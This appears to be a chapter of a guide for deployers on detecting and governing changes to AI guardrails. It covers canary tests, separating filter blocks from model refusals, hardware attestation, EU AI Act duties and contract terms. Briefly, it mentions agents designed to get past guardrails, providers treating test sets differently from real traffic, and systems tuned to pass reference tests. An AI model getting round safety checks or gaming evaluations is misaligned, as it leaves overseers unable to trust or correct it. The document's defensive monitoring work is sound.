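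Logs need separate fields for blocks and failures. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions in stories, labels every attempt as filtered, lost in transport, invalid or answered. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, but the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. A log that recorded only right and wrong answers would have made the model appear to fail nearly every attempt. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) put the question "How do I hunt down a human?" to a model on Azure, and Microsoft's filter returned a 400 error. The study counted this as a refusal, but also set the field `provider_filter_blocked` to true.

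An error code doesn't always show whether a guardrail blocked a request or the service failed. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) reports that 123 harmful prompts sent to an open-weight model through OpenRouter returned a 403 error. Harmless requests such as "Say OK", sent with the same key in the same period to rule out an outage, got answers in under a second. The paper concludes that the model's host was filtering prompts before the model received them. A deployer can run the same test whenever errors suddenly rise.

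The version name in a response can reveal a change that the provider acknowledges, but it can't rule out an unacknowledged one, because the provider's own server writes the name. If the provider changes a classifier but keeps the name, the deployer's log will show no change. Abraham and Bucknall make this point about the `model` field in API responses, even when it contains a date.

### A canary test with 500 prompts

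To check the claim, the deployer can use a canary set, a fixed set of test prompts sent repeatedly to see whether the guardrail's decisions have changed. Suppose the deployer sends 500 prompts on one Monday and again on the next, with these results (invented figures):

| | Flagged the second time | Passed the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the first time | 165 | 35 |
| Passed the first time | 10 | 290 |

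McNemar's test ignores the 455 prompts with the same verdict both times and asks whether the other 45 lean in one direction. If the guardrail hadn't changed, a prompt would be as likely to move one way as the other, so the deployer would expect 22 or 23 in each direction. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

(35 − 10)²/(35 + 10) = 625/45 ≈ 13.9

Random variation alone would produce a value this high in only about 1 in 5,000 tests. The usual cut-off, which allows a false alarm in 1 in 20 tests, is 3.84. The guardrail has almost certainly become looser on these prompts.

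The test detects a change only when verdicts move mostly in one direction. If 23 prompts had moved one way and 22 the other, the statistic would be 0.02, even though 45 verdicts had changed. The deployer should also send the set twice in quick succession to learn how many verdicts normally change. If 5 normally change, then 45 changes are a warning that the guardrail may have changed, whatever their direction.

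Some verdicts change because the guardrail is nondeterministic, meaning it can give the same text different verdicts on different tries. McNemar's test remains valid if each prompt varies independently, because the noise is equally likely to change a verdict in either direction. But the noise can hide a real change in the guardrail. With 40 random changes added in each direction, the counts would be 75 and 50 and the statistic would fall to 5.0, a value that random variation alone reaches about once in 40 tests.

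Timeouts and other errors can also cause false alarms. If the check times out on 25 prompts that it would have flagged and the gateway fails open, all 25 change from flagged to passed. The deployer has to exclude such errors and send those prompts again. False alarms can also occur if the deployer chose prompts because the guardrail had flagged them once. Some will have been borderline and will pass the next time even if nothing has changed. Running a new baseline after choosing the prompts avoids this.

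The amount of noise depends on the system. In a small test in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), guardrails gave identical verdicts on 24 scenarios in each of three runs at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. Chishti and colleagues found more variation between runs in their programming tests and leave open how many runs are enough. A deployer can send each prompt five times and use the majority verdict, but the five replies still count as one prompt. Counting them separately could inflate 35 and 10 to 175 and 50, and raise the statistic to 69.4.

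Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A deployer who runs the test every day with a cut-off of 3.84 should expect about 18 a year. A cut-off of 9 reduces that to about one, and 13.9 is still well above it. But keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% would require a cut-off of about 14.5, which 13.9 narrowly misses. Sending the set again straight away is usually easier than raising the cut-off, because a real change will still be there and a chance result probably won't.

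If the service returns scores, the deployer should compare those too, because they can shift before any verdict changes. The harmless prompts that Shire and Kim use to check a threshold can also be part of the canary set.

### How well monitoring has worked

Researchers have tried similar monitoring on hosted language models. For *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), they hosted a model themselves, sampled its answers every hour and made five types of change to it. They detected every change in the next sample except a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 samples to detect.

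A larger study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), queried 189 endpoints at 10 commercial providers every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the first token of an answer. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, although Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Outside monitoring can therefore give good reason to suspect a change, but the provider may not confirm it.

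In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent Wikipedia text on 421 topics biweekly to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues suggest links to political events at the time, but their only evidence is the timing. Both changes were in model refusals, and the pattern alone doesn't show whether training or a filter caused them.

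### Finding requests that skip the check

A guardrail can also stay the same but not run on every request. The deployer can detect this by sending probes that the guardrail always flags. If one passes, the guardrail can't have run on it.

Suppose 1% of requests skip the check, independently of each other. The chance that all *n* probes get checked is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 300 probes, so the deployer has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one skip. If only 0.1% of requests skip the check, the deployer needs about 3,000 probes for the same chance.

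These figures assume that the deployer can detect every skip. If the model itself refuses the probe, the user gets a refusal whether or not the guardrail ran. The deployer then needs something that distinguishes a guardrail block from a model refusal, such as Azure's error code. The deployer can also put a made-up word on the guardrail's blocklist and use it as the probe. The model would not refuse the word, and the deployer avoids sending hundreds of harmful prompts to a provider that bans accounts for repeated violations. However, this tests the blocklist and not the classifier.

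Skips may not be independent either. A single outage of about seven hours leaves roughly 1% of a month's requests unchecked. If the deployer sends all 300 probes within a few minutes, there is about a 1% chance that they fall in the outage. If the deployer sends one every 2.4 hours throughout the month, about three will fall in it. The probes also have to take the same routes as real requests. If customers get streamed answers and the probes don't, the probes won't detect that streaming has turned off the output guardrails.

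### What fixed prompts miss

Like the stored prompts used to reset a threshold, a canary set has to resemble what users send, and it can't include jailbreaks that don't exist yet. A provider that recognised the set could also treat it differently from real traffic, so the deployer should keep some prompts private and replace a few regularly.

Prompts sent alone can also be a poor substitute for what the guardrail receives in normal use. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports tests of five guardrails in which adding one harmless, irrelevant document to the text flipped some verdicts. If Ana's chatbot attaches help pages to each message, the canary prompts need them too.

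Stable verdicts can also be consistently wrong. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* uses 24 scenarios in which an action looks harmless but would do damage in the circumstances. Llama Guard 4, which received only the proposed action, caught none of them. A language model that also received the circumstances caught all 24.

### Estimating errors on private messages

Real messages would fill many of these gaps, but privacy rules often forbid staff to read them. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose in *CorrectGuard* giving each message and the guardrail's verdict to a second model, which estimates whether the verdict is right. The second model needs no access to the guardrail's internals, and it learns from public examples with known answers, so nobody has to read or label a customer's message.

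Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested the idea on 13 datasets. They held out one dataset at a time to imitate unfamiliar traffic, and used three open-weight guardrails as stand-ins for closed ones. In the simplest version, GPT-5.4 received ten labelled examples. Trusting every verdict from the weakest guardrail, Granite Guardian, would be correct 58% of the time, while GPT-5.4 could tell Granite Guardian's right verdicts from its wrong ones 84% of the time. For the strongest guardrail, the improvement was smaller, from 69% to about 82%.

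In this version, a machine still reads the messages. For customers who forbid even that, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each message with a noisy fingerprint of 3,072 bits. The improvement then almost disappeared. It was at most about 3 percentage points, and for one guardrail the result was slightly worse than trusting every verdict.

CorrectGuard isn't accurate enough to estimate a guardrail's overall error rate, since even the best version that produced probabilities was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues recommend it for ranking verdicts, so that a deployer can accept the most trustworthy ones and send the rest to a stronger check. When up to 15% of the accepted verdicts were allowed to be wrong, the best versions accepted between 37.5% and 52% of all verdicts.

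They didn't test it on a guardrail that changed over time. A deployer could watch for a jump in the share of doubtful verdicts, but a new kind of customer could also cause one. Running the canary set at the same time would help separate the two causes, because its prompts stay the same.

### Was it the guardrail or the model?

After an alarm, the deployer needs to know which part of the product changed, which is hard to tell from a refusal alone.

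*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates a guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals when the guardrail replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. It counts exact matches to that message as blocks, then counts the model's refusals among the prompts that got through. The method works on saved records, without rerunning the prompts. In one test of 100 disguised attacks, the guardrail blocked 28 and the model refused another 34, so the guardrail accounted for 45% of the 62 refusals.

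The total number of refusals can hide a large change in how many the guardrail makes. When the harmful request was inside an image, a product with a guardrail that could read images refused 100 times out of 100, and the guardrail made 99 of those refusals. With a text-only guardrail and the same model, the product still refused 91 times, but all of them came from the model. A deployer who replaced the first guardrail with the second would see refusals fall by 9% and might not realise that the guardrail no longer caught harmful requests in images.

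The same kind of count is useful before and after a suspected change. Suppose that in March a guardrail blocks 60 of 100 harmful canary prompts, and the model refuses 30 of the other 40. In April the guardrail blocks only 20 of the original 60, and the model refuses 60 of the 80 prompts it receives. Blocks and refusals together have fallen only from 90 to 80, but blocks alone have fallen by two-thirds. The deployer can check whether the model changed too by looking at the 40 prompts that reached it both times. If it still refuses about 30 of them, it probably hasn't changed.

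An output check needs a different comparison, because a new model writes new answers. The deployer can send the saved March answers through the check again. If the verdicts are the same as before, the change is probably in the model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing, recommends isolating one variable when a model and its instructions change together, which can save deployers some of this work.

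Deployers have to rely on error codes and stop reasons to tell when a provider's built-in guardrail has acted. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used such signals to sort Claude Opus 5's refusals across 7,664 prompts. An input classifier stopped 794 prompts, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Earlier researchers had labelled 517 of the 794 stopped prompts harmless. Anyone who saw only the total number of refusals might have blamed the model for being too cautious.

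Without codes, the wording of replies can be a clue. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) suggests looking for identical replies to clearly different questions. These probably come from a filter, because refusals written by a model tend to vary. This test fails if the guardrail changes an answer without blocking it. According to *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), behaviour that a provider adds while the model is running can be hard to distinguish from behaviour learned in training. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5 would have been of this kind.

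### What providers let outsiders verify

All these tests infer a change from behaviour. It would be simpler to confirm that the system in service is the one the provider evaluated. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a preprint with a scorecard of how far nine model providers and seven hosting services make this possible. Its 29 questions cover such things as version names, public records of changes and safety evaluations. These are some of the results for the nine providers:

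| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented name that fixes one version | 5 |
| A list of which version each alias points to | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to link an API response to the evaluated version | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

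OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but it doesn't specify which dated API version, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, produced them. Anthropic comes closest to solving this problem because it names a fixed version in its evaluations, but outsiders still can't confirm that their requests go to that version.

One person scored all the providers. A co-author then audited the evidence for each score but didn't rescore them, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. The scorecard measures what providers disclose, so a low score isn't evidence of secret changes.

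Providers could do more. The hosting service Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes whenever they do. An evaluator can record the hash and request that exact version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run it.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code ran, can remove the need for that trust. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer where code can run but the machine's owner can't read or alter it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the word "attestation" more broadly, to include assurances about a model's performance or fairness.

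Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents in Amazon's cloud. It lets a developer prove that an answer went through a particular open-source guardrail:

1. The developer packages the guardrail and its settings with a wrapper program. The code for all of this is public.
2. The enclave loads the package, and the hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of that code.
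3. The developer then adds the agent, including its private instructions. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so it can stay secret.
4. The wrapper sends the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail.
5. The enclave issues a signed statement that contains the measurement and a hash of the prompt and the answer.
6. The user checks that the signature traces back to Amazon, that the measurement matches the public code, and that the hash matches the conversation.

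For the sixth step, users need to know what the measurement should be. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a similar check for safety audits, in which users rebuild the software from its source code or rely on somebody who has. One honest person who rebuilds it and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Users also supply a fresh random number that the statement must include, so nobody can reuse an old statement.

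When Jin and colleagues tried to cheat their own system, the checks detected altered guardrail code in all 10 attempts, a changed byte in the statement in all 100, and a changed answer in all 100. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average time to generate an answer rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Producing the statement took about another 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18.5 times as much, but that is still only about $138 a month.

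A valid statement proves that the specified open-source code ran on this answer, but not that the guardrail was adequate. In the same paper, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, so a user could receive a harmful answer with a valid statement. A dishonest developer could also study the public code and design an agent that gets past the guardrail.

The proof also would not have shown whether OpenRouter had silently replaced the classifier. Jin and colleagues called Llama Guard through OpenRouter's API, so the enclave measured the code that made the call but not the classifier itself. Closing this gap would require running the classifier inside an enclave too, which would probably cost more.

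Measurement can miss the rules in the same way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running a gateway in an enclave, but warns that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is benign. If the gateway loaded its rules from an outside database, an administrator could still switch off guardrails, as with a signed copy of LiteLLM. One remedy, described in *KNOX* (2026), is to sign the policy together with the inputs used to derive it, so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one unnoticed.

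For an ordinary deployer, attestation is probably worth the expense only when users have a strong reason to distrust whoever runs the guardrail. The defence contracts meet that condition, but they also involve the most capable opponent, a government. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, and rated none of them adequate against a state-level deployer with advanced capabilities. Attestation depends on secrets held in the chip and keys held by its manufacturer, and a government may be able to access both.

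## Who must disclose and retest a changed guardrail

In the European Union, whether anyone has a duty to announce a guardrail change depends mainly on what the product is for. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on changes to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but its requirements for those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The deployer of an ordinary support chatbot has to rely mostly on its contracts.

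The Act also gives "provider" and "deployer" specific legal meanings. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a web edition of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. So the company that builds Ana's chatbot and runs it under its own brand is probably the chatbot's legal provider, while the company that trained the model is the model's legal provider.

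In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk requirements. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses, gives the current dates:

| Who | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
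| Company that runs an ordinary chatbot | Telling users that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Seller of a high-risk system for a use such as recruitment, credit or education | The high-risk requirements, such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Seller of AI in a regulated product such as a medical device or a lift | The same | 2 August 2028 |

### When a high-risk system needs a new assessment

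A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and it needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after launch that wasn't foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose.

The definition doesn't mention guardrails. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, suggests that official guidance should list changes to safeguards among those that may affect compliance. Its examples are reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds. This is a proposed reading of the law, and the project had support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells guardrails. But the reading is sensible, because the requirements cover risk management, accuracy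 and robustness, and a guardrail can affect all three.

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, with an output guardrail that removes comments about their health. If the company switches to a guardrail that misses a third of those comments, the change probably affects compliance. The tool then needs a new assessment, unless the original one already covered the planned switch. The EU's general guide to product rules isn't binding, but according to CERRE, it lets companies skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. The company would retest the guardrail and whatever depends on it, but could keep its other evidence about how the tool ranks people.

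The company can avoid some of these reassessments by describing planned updates in its original assessment. For example, it could state that it will retrain the guardrail every month, keep the false-positive rate below 2% and catch at least 95% of comments about health. Updates within those limits would then be part of the plan. A plan that allowed any guardrail would be useless as a safety check. CERRE notes that even systems meant to keep learning after launch must stay within the limits of their risk assessment.

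A planned update to one system can still make another perform worse. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses that score to decide how readily to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under a plan it had declared in advance, making them more accurate for elderly patients. That update probably isn't a substantial modification, but the second system was designed around the old scores, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it. A deployer that keeps its old threshold after a moderation vendor recalibrates its classifier has the same problem.

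Small updates can also add up to a large change. If ten updates each lower a guardrail's catch rate by one percentage point, from 90% to 80% in total, the share of harmful items that get past it doubles from 10% to 20%. CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial one, and admits that this would add to companies' compliance costs.

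The rules may discourage improvements to older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply gets a grace period, which ends if its design changes significantly. Whether a new guardrail counts as a significant design change is open to interpretation. A company with an old recruitment tool might leave a weak guardrail in place because replacing it could bring the whole tool under the Act.

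### When somebody else makes the change

According to CERRE, any company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider under Article 25 and takes over the seller's duties. An employer that buys the ranking tool and switches off its guardrail could therefore become responsible for the new assessment. The original seller would have to supply information and reasonable technical access.

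Responsibility is less clear when a guardrail vendor retrains its classifier overnight. The definition covers a change to the system without specifying who makes it, so the seller of the ranking tool could have a substantially modified product without knowing it.

Article 25 partly deals with this by requiring suppliers of components and services for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's seller. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the seller needs to comply. But CERRE finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies should tell each other about modifications. The Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. The seller should therefore include a requirement for advance notice of classifier updates in the agreement.

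A guardrail can also help keep a general-purpose product out of the high-risk category. Suppose an office assistant has a filter that refuses to rank job applicants, and a customer removes the filter to build a recruitment tool. The customer becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the assistant's purpose. If the assistant's maker had clearly ruled out such a change, it has no duty to help with the new assessment. CERRE leaves it to future guidance whether a written ban would be enough or the maker would also need technical safeguards.

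### General-purpose models and ordinary products

A company that supplies a general-purpose model has no conformity assessment against which to compare a changed guardrail. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ansari points out that this threshold does not reflect what happens when the model is in use. A provider could replace every classifier around the model without changing the number of training operations. The Commission's guidelines include a measure of whether a modification is substantial, but according to Abraham and Bucknall, it is also based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning.

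Model providers can also follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers documentation, monitoring and the reporting of updates. They can rely on the code to show how they comply, but it has limited legal effect. Abraham and Bucknall complain that such frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining these terms.

The code is more specific about responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's Commitment 8, under which providers must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If a provider loosens its weapons classifier, someone should therefore own the resulting risk and someone should be responsible for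 assurance. That helps a regulator find the right person to question, but it doesn't notify the deployer of the change.

The duties are lightest for ordinary chatbots. A shop must tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, but this duty doesn't prevent it from changing its guardrail, even every night.

The important exception is the Digital Omnibus's ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The European Union lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. If an image generator depends on its filter to be lawful, switching the filter off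 could therefore bring it under the ban. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It isn't clear how the ban applies when a company removes a filter after launch. The ban covers "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which the Act defines by the first supply of a system. But the explanatory text also expects companies to correct misuse that they observe or that people report to them, so a company that removed a working filter and ignored the resulting misuse would have a weak defence. A business that uses such a system for lawful purposes doesn't break the ban merely because the system's safeguards are inadequate.

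The Omnibus also affects who investigates. If OpenAI changed a filter in ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. A national authority would normally supervise a support chatbot that another company had built on the same model.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

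- A capability trigger applies when a change shifts benchmark results beyond a set limit, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a new dangerous capability. The provider must then re-evaluate the model in full.
- A drift trigger applies when the system's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit, even if nobody has identified a dangerous change. The provider must then update its documentation.
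- A component trigger applies when the provider modifies something around the model, such as a classifier, the standing instructions or the routing. The provider must then log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would change the most for guardrails, because a provider that replaced a classifier would have to disclose it even if every test gave the same result as before. This goes further than Abraham and Bucknall's own definition of a silent update, which covers only changes that materially affect what users experience. The broader rule makes sense because a provider always knows that it has replaced a classifier, but whether the effect is judged material depends on which tests somebody chose to run.

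Their paper gives only illustrative thresholds, and doesn't try the triggers on particular guardrail changes. Applied to three common ones, they would work roughly like this:

| Change | Capability trigger | Drift trigger | Component trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected blocklist entry | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Replaced classifier | If refusals change enough | If answers change enough | Yes |
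| Filter disabled for one customer | Not visible from other accounts | Not visible from other accounts | Unclear |

Suppose an operator narrows a blocklist entry that has been blocking "kill a child process". If 3 of 10,000 test prompts contain the phrase, at most 0.03% of the results change, and hardly anyone would be interested in a public notice. A short edit can also have a large effect. If an operator accidentally cut an entry from "kill yourself" to "kill", it would block requests from programmers, pest controllers and crime novelists. Both edits merit a brief log entry with a time and version, but a warning to customers makes sense only if a quick test shows a noticeable effect.

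The replaced classifier is the best argument for the component trigger. In the earlier invented example, swapping one guardrail for another raised the share of harmful prompts that got through from 2% to 8%, so four times as many harmful answers reached users. A capability trigger with a threshold of 10 percentage points would miss this change, while the component trigger would catch it wherever that threshold was set.

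The scheme works poorly when a provider disables a filter for one customer. Tests from an ordinary account would still go through the filter, so they would miss the change. A public notice naming the customer could reveal a confidential arrangement and show attackers which account to steal. It would be better for the provider to publish how many customers have the filter off and for what kinds of use, and to give the names only to a regulator. The customer should tell its own users if the missing filter affects them.

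### Notices nobody reads, slow repairs and help for attackers

The component trigger could produce so many notices that deployers would leave most of them unread and miss important ones. Abraham and Bucknall list seven kinds of component. If a provider changed each of them once a week, it would issue 364 notices a year, and a deployer with three such providers would get more than 1,000.

A machine-readable change log would solve much of this. The deployer's software could ignore changes to components the product doesn't use, rerun the canary set after a classifier change, and alert a person only if the results changed. The provider could reserve emails for changes that also set off one of the other triggers. Only two of the nine model providers in the scorecard offered a machine-readable change feed.

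Disclosure need not delay an urgent repair, such as blocking a new jailbreak, because the component trigger gives the provider time to report a change after making it. But if a full re-evaluation had to finish before the repair went live, the jailbreak would keep working in the meantime. A better rule would let the provider make the repair at once, run a short test for false positives the same day, and complete the full evaluation afterwards.

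That fast route should mainly be for making a guardrail stricter, because a provider can usually wait for test results before loosening one. But loosening is sometimes urgent, such as when a faulty update has started to block a crisis service's conversations with suicidal people.

The worry about attackers deserves more weight. A notice that a provider has replaced its weapons classifier prompts people to retry old jailbreaks, and a description of what the new one misses would help them much more. But a deployer doesn't need that description to retest. It would be enough to know when the change happened, which component changed, the old and new version names, and whether to expect more or fewer flags.

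The provider can also delay the public notice until a repair has reached every server, and tell deployers privately in the meantime. Private notice works for a vendor with thirty customers, but if there are thirty thousand, some may be attackers, because anyone can open an account. For the few classifiers that guard against mass harm, a provider could give the details only to a regulator and tell customers just that something has changed. Deployers would find this frustrating, but they could still run their tests.

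Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the triggers because of the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They also admit that a provider could tune its system to pass the reference tests while the system's behaviour changed in ways the tests don't cover. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules on disclosing changes. Such rules can therefore work in industries with fast-moving technology, though few of those industries change a safety component as often as a guardrail vendor may retrain a classifier.

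### What a deployer can put in a contract

The triggers are only a proposal, so deployers who want notice now have to bargain for it. For Ana's chatbot, a contract with the moderation vendor could include the following terms (the periods are examples):

- The vendor keeps a named version of the classifier unchanged for at least 12 months, including its categories and default thresholds.
- It gives 30 days' notice of a new version. For an urgent security repair, it can act immediately but must give notice within 24 hours.
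- Both versions are available for at least 30 days, so that the deployer can send the same messages to each and compare the verdicts.
- The deployer can return to the old version for 60 days after switching, unless the old version has a serious security flaw.
- After an outage, the vendor reports when it began and ended, which checks it affected, and whether the service returned errors or unchecked results.

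The notice term should cover changes to the software around the classifier, a new owner, and a new processing location. The parallel period is probably the most valuable term because it lets the deployer find new thresholds before the change affects users.

The deployer also needs permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model providers restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit it outright, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader terms on competing products that could plausibly be read as prohibiting it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and press reports named benchmarking among its concerns. A shop that runs 500 canary prompts a week isn't building a rival model, but a sentence in the contract permitting these tests would remove any doubt.

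Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark in good faith for research, auditing or governance. One of their suggested conditions is non-commercial intent, which might exclude a shop testing its own product, so deployers would still need the clause.

Under their standard arrangements, Google lets deployers choose a filter version, while OpenAI usually gives six months' warning before it retires a version. Google's approach is more useful to a deployer who needs stable verdicts.

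Retirement dates can also depend on who hosts the service. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock platform listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The deployer should therefore get its notice period from the company it pays, because the developer's announcement may not apply to it.

Liability terms are worth reading, but their value is easy to overestimate. If a vendor charges $500 a month and limits its liability to a year's fees, the deployer can recover at most $6,000, which might not cover the first week of legal work after a serious incident. The right to leave quickly, with logs and settings in a usable format, may be worth more. A small deployer probably can't negotiate these terms, but it can compare vendors' standard terms before choosing.

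### A release rule for guardrails

A contract gives the deployer time to test, but someone has to decide which results are good enough. Chishti and colleagues propose separate tests and a separate limit for each type of risk, and want deployers to reject updates that fail. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests of database code, always format its output correctly, and have no security violations.

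Separate limits matter because an overall average can hide a serious decline in one category. Suppose a deployer tests a guardrail on 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 of them about self-harm (invented figures). The old version catches 90 of the self-harm prompts and 855 of the other 900, or 94.5% overall. The new version catches 70 of the self-harm prompts and 882 of the others, or 95.2% overall. A single limit of 95% would reject the old version and accept the new one, even though the new one misses three times as many self-harm prompts and would be a much worse choice for a service that supports people in distress.

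The researchers chose their own limits by intuition and did not say how to set them when results vary between runs. The size of the test set matters a great deal. If a guardrail leaks no personal data in 100 tests, its true leak rate could still be as high as 3%, because a guardrail with that rate would pass all 100 tests about 5% of the time. Conversely, a guardrail that catches 95% of harmful prompts would catch fewer than 95 in about 38% of 100-prompt tests. The deployer can use a larger test set, or retest after a narrow failure instead of automatically rejecting the guardrail.

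For Ana's chatbot, a workable rule might require the new version to mask every email address in 3,000 test messages, catch at least as many self-harm prompts as the old version, and flag no more than 1% of ordinary customer questions. A named person would have to approve any exception and record the reason. If the update failed, the chatbot would stay on the old version while the deployer adjusted the threshold or asked the vendor for a fix. The deployer should apply the same rule when its own staff edit a blocklist or move a check to the gateway, because a bad change affects Ana the same way whoever makes it.
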